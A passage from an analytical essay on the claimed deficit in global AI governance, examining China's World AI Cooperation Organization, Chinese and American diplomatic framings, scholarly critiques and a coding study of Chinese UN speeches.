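| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Council of Europe treaty | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the only organisation that is open to any state, sets no conditions on a state's political values, and puts development first. Only China's own 2023 initiative shares these features, and it is a declaration rather than an organisation.

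The formula deserves some caution. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so scores can run from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0, the same as UNESCO's recommendation. That recommendation is also as open as WAICO and only half a point from China's 2023 initiative, a difference of one coding step on one principle. The empty space around WAICO therefore depends partly on where one sets its boundary. Guey and colleagues argue that UNESCO belongs elsewhere because its recommendation is anchored in human rights. This is reasonable, but they had not yet tested whether independent coders would give the same scores.

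With its founding agreement, WAICO now has a charter and a defined list of members, which are two of the five features of formalisation. The foreign ministry's account of the agreement mentions a headquarters in Shanghai but no secretariat, budget or voting rules. Treaties of this kind usually provide for these, so WAICO may have more of the five features. Who pays and who decides will matter a great deal because China is by far the strongest AI power in the organisation.

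Guey and colleagues also predicted that mostly developing countries would join, that there would be no political test for entry, and that membership would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, the group founded mainly by rich democracies. The early signatories, which include Pakistan, Laos, Ethiopia and Cameroon, broadly fit these predictions, and the ministry's summary mentions no political test. There is some overlap, since Brazil and Serbia, both listed as founders in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, had joined the Global Partnership. WAICO gives a seat to Ethiopia, which was in none of the seven initiatives.

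### Does another organisation add to the fragmentation?

A commentary in China's Economic Daily in November 2026 presented WAICO as a response to lagging rules, fragmented governance and weak representation of developing countries. The claim about representation is the easiest to accept. An obvious objection to the claim about fragmentation is that WAICO adds another institution, outside the UN, to a field that already had more than a hundred. China's 2023 initiative had backed discussing a body inside the UN framework.

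Xue answered this in the July interview that Pekingnology translated. He called the idea that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas a "complete misconception". He argued that the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy and the power to bring countries together, but that somebody still has to turn its decisions into concrete action, which WAICO would do. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. His presence suggests that he did not see WAICO as a hostile rival, but it does not commit the UN's members to anything.

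Whether Xue is right will depend on what WAICO does. If it trains officials, pays for computing power and tests models for countries that cannot do these things themselves, it will do work that the UN has trouble funding. If it starts writing standards, it will add another set to reconcile with the existing ones. The agreement allows both. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives.

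Jiang and Jiang warn that bodies outside the UN compete with it for governments' attention, and they name the European Union's rules, the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima process. By the same reasoning, WAICO competes with the UN too. A formal link to the UN could reduce the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, is independent but reports to the General Assembly every year. WAICO's agreement requires it to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, which is a much looser tie.

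Guey and colleagues think that WAICO may end up mainly coordinating the Global South, as "a caucus with an address". That could reduce fragmentation a little, because 38 states are easier to negotiate with when they share a position. It could also entrench a division into two camps. Either way, WAICO does not deal with rivalry, since the United States has not joined.

### Jiang Xiaojuan's dissent

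All these remedies are based on the assumption that AI needs more coordination from above. Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist and former deputy secretary-general of China's State Council, doubts that most governance should happen at that level. In *分布式AI治理* (2025), she accepts much of the diagnosis, noting that institutions issued at least 200 sets of AI principles and guidelines between 2016 and mid-2022, with little practical result. But she blames the attempt to write uniform rules for everyone, rather than the poor tools and national competition that I-AIIG cites.

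She gives three reasons. Regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the people involved in them. Companies have stronger incentives to develop AI than officials have to govern it. And making a law takes longer than making a new model. The EU spent three years and four months on its AI Act, and ChatGPT was released midway through. She adds that people who stand to lose from a proposed rule can now see this quickly, so they resist it early.

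Her alternative is *distributed governance*, a network of voluntary communities formed by companies, users, standards bodies and research institutes with a common interest. Each community would agree on rules and use technical means, such as audits and shared tests, to check that members keep them. She compares the result to a bazaar rather than a cathedral designed by a few people. She sees this variety as the way governance keeps up, whereas I-AIIG considers it part of the problem.

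Her best example comes from Tencent, a Chinese internet company. In the early 2025 terms of its AI assistant Yuanbao, the company claimed permanent, irrevocable rights to whatever users uploaded. Users protested, and between 1 and 5 March, without any statement from the government, Tencent revised the terms three times, apologised, and stopped using their content by default to improve the model. She also cites a safety-testing standard for AI agents as a case of US-China cooperation without a treaty. Ant Group, Tsinghua University and China Telecom drew it up with more than twenty institutions, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

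Pressure from users worked in the Yuanbao case because anyone could read the terms and users could easily switch to another assistant. Patients at a clinic cannot see that a model has begun to recommend wrong doses. Pressure from users also comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible, and the premise about speed was strongest in those cases.

Jiang Xiaojuan concedes much of this. She wants governments and international organisations to keep control of malicious uses and of military and national questions, because voluntary communities have too little force there. She would also make companies disclose how their systems work, because outsiders cannot judge them otherwise. This is close to I-AIIG's third recommendation, that companies turn their voluntary safety frameworks into something others can audit and verify. Both proposals need an authority that can demand the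 evidence. The EU has such powers over the most capable models in its market, but no global body does.

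## Who is blamed for the deficit, and whether the claim serves China's interests

Chinese texts on the deficit often combine three claims: that a gap exists between AI and its governance, that particular states caused it, and that China's proposals should fill it. A reader can accept one without accepting the others. A diplomat could agree that AI is badly governed, blame no particular state, and prefer a European treaty to a Chinese organisation.

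It is easy to find Chinese sources that move directly from describing a gap in AI governance to offering China's approach as the remedy. In February 2025 an article in China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, called the existing system "fragmented" and began its next paragraph, "In this context, China's approach to AI governance offers a unique perspective." But fragmentation is not a reason to prefer one country's approach to another's. Ma (2025) made the same move that September in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, delivered at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue. He asked how the world could steer a fast-moving technology and answered with the GGI, which he described as "presenting Chinese solutions". He then presented WAICO as a response to "the calls of the Global South".

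Xue does something similar in the conversation that Tracking People's Daily translated. He says that rules lag behind generative AI and that "therefore" the agile governance China advocates has attracted international attention. His inference is easier to defend, because a lag is at least a reason to try a faster method.

### Export controls and the "small yard"

Chinese commentators usually blame Washington, though they tend not to name it. Xue says that "a few countries" have cut technological ties and put up "small yard, high fences" (小院高墙). The phrase comes from American policy debates, where Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used it to describe strict controls on a small number of important technologies.

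In Xue's account, these blockades damage research and industrial networks that were once closely connected. The leading AI states lose trust in each other, barriers in technology and in rules grow together, and the resulting rules bind fewer countries. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, made a narrower version of this charge in July 2024. According to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*, he said proposed American curbs on investment in Chinese AI could divide the world's standards and rules.

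The charge also covers small clubs of like-minded states, and a recent example supports it. In June 2026, an American official rejected a global framework for AI at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led technology partnership that does not include China. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he instead proposed "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies.

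Timing is a problem for the charge that export controls fragmented AI governance. The American chip ban dates from October 2022, but the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic article on China's role in AI governance, calls the field "fragmented", citing studies from 2019 and 2021. The chip ban may have made the fragmentation worse, but it cannot have started it. A defender of the charge could point to earlier measures, such as the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, but those don't explain why so many institutions each wanted their own set of principles.

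The other two scholars in the People's Daily conversation also name causes that have little to do with the United States and would remain even if it lifted every export control. Tang Shiqi points to companies, which control the leading models and vast amounts of user data while officials increasingly rely on AI to make decisions. He adds that AI lacks a "governance anchor point", an observable thing to regulate, which trade and climate change have. Song Guoyou says that some countries with little AI have not felt its effects and are in no hurry to govern it, and that large companies resist a government-led system because they want to keep their profits and market lead.

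Song and Tang also blame protectionism and technological nationalism. But Tang's description of countries that put their own technological security before the global public interest could apply to China as much as to the United States. Ma describes a Global South calling for action, while Song's remark about unenthusiastic countries suggests that only some governments are.

Not all Chinese institutions assign blame for the deficit. *Beyond the AI race*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, says that China and the United States "share a responsibility to cooperate".

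### How often Chinese diplomats blame the West

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), two researchers at the University of Lodz in Poland, measured this for one setting in *Framing AI at the UN*. They collected 794 Chinese-language documents containing Chinese diplomats' UN speeches from 2024 and 2025, coded passages by theme, and counted how often AI shared a passage with each other theme. AI accounted for 322 of the 8,451 coded segments. As a rough baseline, the last column below gives each theme's share of all the segments not coded as AI, calculated from the paper's totals.

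| Theme | Times paired with AI | Share of AI pairings | Baseline share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 165 | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Governance | 121 | 29.4% | 7.9% |
| Security | 54 | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| Society | 36 | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| Economy | 29 | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Hegemony and the West | 7 | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that Chinese diplomats mostly frame AI apart from great-power rivalry. The seven pairings of AI with hegemony are weak evidence for this, because hegemony is rare throughout the speeches and only about twelve pairings would be expected at the baseline rate. (This estimate uses the 232 hegemony segments in their table. They give the total elsewhere as 196 and 415, and 415 would raise the estimate to about twenty.) Their wider count, which adds references to the United States, is better evidence. It has 648 segments, so about thirty pairings with AI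 would be expected, but they found only eight. Chinese diplomats do talk about the United States at the UN, but seldom in the same passage as AI.

Counting themes can miss a veiled accusation, however. The speeches also condemn "small circles" aimed at specific countries, "decoupling" and discriminatory barriers. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło themselves describe this as a clear but implicit critique of the West.

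They also find that the speeches are deliberately vague, repeating words such as "fairness" and "inclusiveness" without defining them, and that they omit surveillance, cross-border data flows and the dominance of private companies. Tang wrote freely about the power of companies in the Communist Party's newspaper, so the subject is not taboo in China. Diplomats may leave it out because they want broad agreement, or because China has powerful AI companies too.

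### Zhang Dongdong's three deficits

In a 2024 article, Zhang, a lecturer at Dalian Maritime University's School of Marxism, finds three deficits in global AI governance and pairs each with one of Xi's general foreign-policy programmes. This makes the article the best case for testing whether a writer has described the problem to fit the solution.

| Deficit | Main complaints | Matching programme |
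|---|---|---|
| Development | Rich countries hold most of the benefits and write the rules; the United States blockades Chinese AI | Global Development Initiative (2021) |
| Security | States disagree about risks, use incompatible terms, and form blocs around standards | Global Security Initiative (2022) |
| Civilisation | States share no common values; the United States builds "technology alliances" on ideology | Global Civilization Initiative (2023) |

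The deficits fit the programmes suspiciously neatly, apparently because Zhang introduces the programmes first and derives the deficits afterwards, under a heading that places them "under the three global initiatives" (三大全球倡议下). Zhang lists no separate deficit for the speed of AI, which I-AIIG's scholars emphasise. Xi announced the GGI a year after the article appeared, so the same method would presumably now produce a fourth deficit, even if nothing about AI had changed.

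Several of Zhang's observations are sound even without the scheme. For example, governments do lack agreed definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapon", a point he takes from unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. The scheme mainly adds blame and a remedy. He faults the United States or the West for each deficit and gives China a leading part in each solution. But he also wants states to build on the Bletchley summit's declaration and UNESCO's recommendation, which are not Chinese initiatives, and a country could do both without endorsing any of Xi's programmes.

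### "Four battles", and sovereignty against human rights

In May 2024 Ma Xinmin, the foreign ministry's legal adviser, described the problem without accusing anyone. In a speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*, he listed four disputes over global AI governance:

- who leads it;
- whose ideas about regulation prevail;
- whether states keep control of data or share it;
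- how to weigh AI development, national security and human rights against one another.

The newsletter's headline calls these "battles" between West and East. Ma's word, 争, can also mean a dispute or contest, and he said that governance had to balance them. He did not assign sides, so the division into West and East is the newsletter author's interpretation, though a plausible one. On Ma's account, a gap could persist simply because states want different things.

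Human rights are the hardest item on his list. If the rules are based on sovereignty, each state decides how to use AI at home, and foreign governments have no standing to object even when police use facial recognition to track peaceful protesters. Rules based on human rights would treat some uses, including that one, as violations even when a government has authorised them.

Ma Zhaoxu, the deputy minister, put "sovereign equality" first among his five principles in September 2025 and did not mention human rights. *From innovation to deployment*, an article on Chinese AI governance, criticises China's promises of inclusivity as "state-centric" and short of practical content. By contrast, Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that a US-led General Assembly resolution of March 2024 called on states to stop using AI systems that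 cannot comply with international human rights law.

The two camps overlap. China took part in the March resolution, and the United States and more than 140 other countries co-sponsored China's resolution on capacity building that July, according to Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*. Ma Xinmin said that international human rights law provides important guidance for AI, and Zhang praises UNESCO's recommendation for protecting human rights.

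The United States has also begun to argue from sovereignty, telling the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology, which the administration wants countries to build on American products. China's version of sovereignty protects a government from foreign interference, while the American version protects it from global regulators. Neither protects citizens from their own government, which is the purpose of human rights law.

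The dispute also covers who should assess AI's risks. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many governments wanted states to shape the UN's scientific panel, while many Western governments preferred independent experts.

### The charge of self-interest

After Xi spoke in Shanghai in July 2026, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, published a critique on its commentary site, The Strategist. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* calls China's efforts "largely self-serving", aimed at catching up in AI and exporting illiberal values. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says that China wants access to foreign chips, talent and models because it needs them at this stage. It also points out that Beijing accuses others of "overstretching"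 national security while using its own control of rare earths, trade and data for security purposes, which weakens the attempt to blame one side for the barriers.

Chinese sources are open about China's interest. In August 2025, a China Daily article called the WAICO proposal a "counterweight" to the American framework and looked forward to a body whose standards Western companies would have to follow. *Shaping AI's Future?* argues that China finds it hard to reshape old institutions such as the International Monetary Fund, but that AI rules are new, so a country that moves early can help write them. It also gives domestic reasons, including the risk of mass unemployment, and mentions I-AIIG as one of the institutes created to give "intellectual support" to China's role.

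Some critics distrust China's remedy without denying the governance gap. *Shaping AI's Future?* accepts that AI is developing faster than the rules for it and that its governance is fragmented. The Strategist urges democracies to strengthen AI governance together before China writes the rules.

The US government goes further. At the Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. CSIS traces this position to the administration's fears of burdensome regulation, unwelcome cultural agendas and Chinese influence. Kratsios also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". In the formula D = N − G, this position puts the need for global governance (N) close to zero, so a lack of global institutions would not be a deficit.

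The US position has not softened. In February, Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI governance "must be local". In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, quotes the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which would mean he opposed strong rules of any kind. Trump also said in these remarks that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management. His government has also agreed to a channel for exchanging warnings with China, which would be pointless if AI posed no cross-border problems.

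Other Western governments are less hostile to global governance, but they do not accept every proposal for it. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the European Union complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process in advance, and Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia, China's partner in the UN group on AI capacity building, abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

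### Motive and diagnosis

The claim of a governance deficit can serve China's interests and still be true. Those interests are a reason to check whether people who do not share them reach the same conclusion. The UN's advisory body, most of whose members were not Chinese, also found a deficit.

Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that several governments said similar things at the General Assembly in September 2026. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called a common legal framework "long overdue" and asked for a UN convention. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a global AI hub so that no country would be excluded. Both countries are American allies with little reason to promote Chinese leadership, and neither proposal depends on China. Pakistan backed calls to slow the most advanced AI, but warned that this "must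 not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan's position is less independent because it signed WAICO's founding agreement.

The journal Nature also endorsed the Chinese remedy. Its 2025 editorial, excerpted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*, said that setting up WAICO was "in all countries' interests" and that governments "should get on board". Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* summarises what appears to be the same argument, that engagement would help to avoid fragmented safety standards. However, WAICO was still a proposal when Nature endorsed it, and no one had signed an agreement.

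China's motive matters more for the remedy than for the diagnosis, because members of an organisation have to trust whoever leads it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, takes Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence of real willingness to coordinate. It quotes Xi's July call for measures to "forestall loss of control". But China gives up little by making such statements, and Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found little about enforcement in the UN speeches. China's acceptance of a rule that constrains it, such as outside inspection of its AI laboratories, would be stronger evidence.
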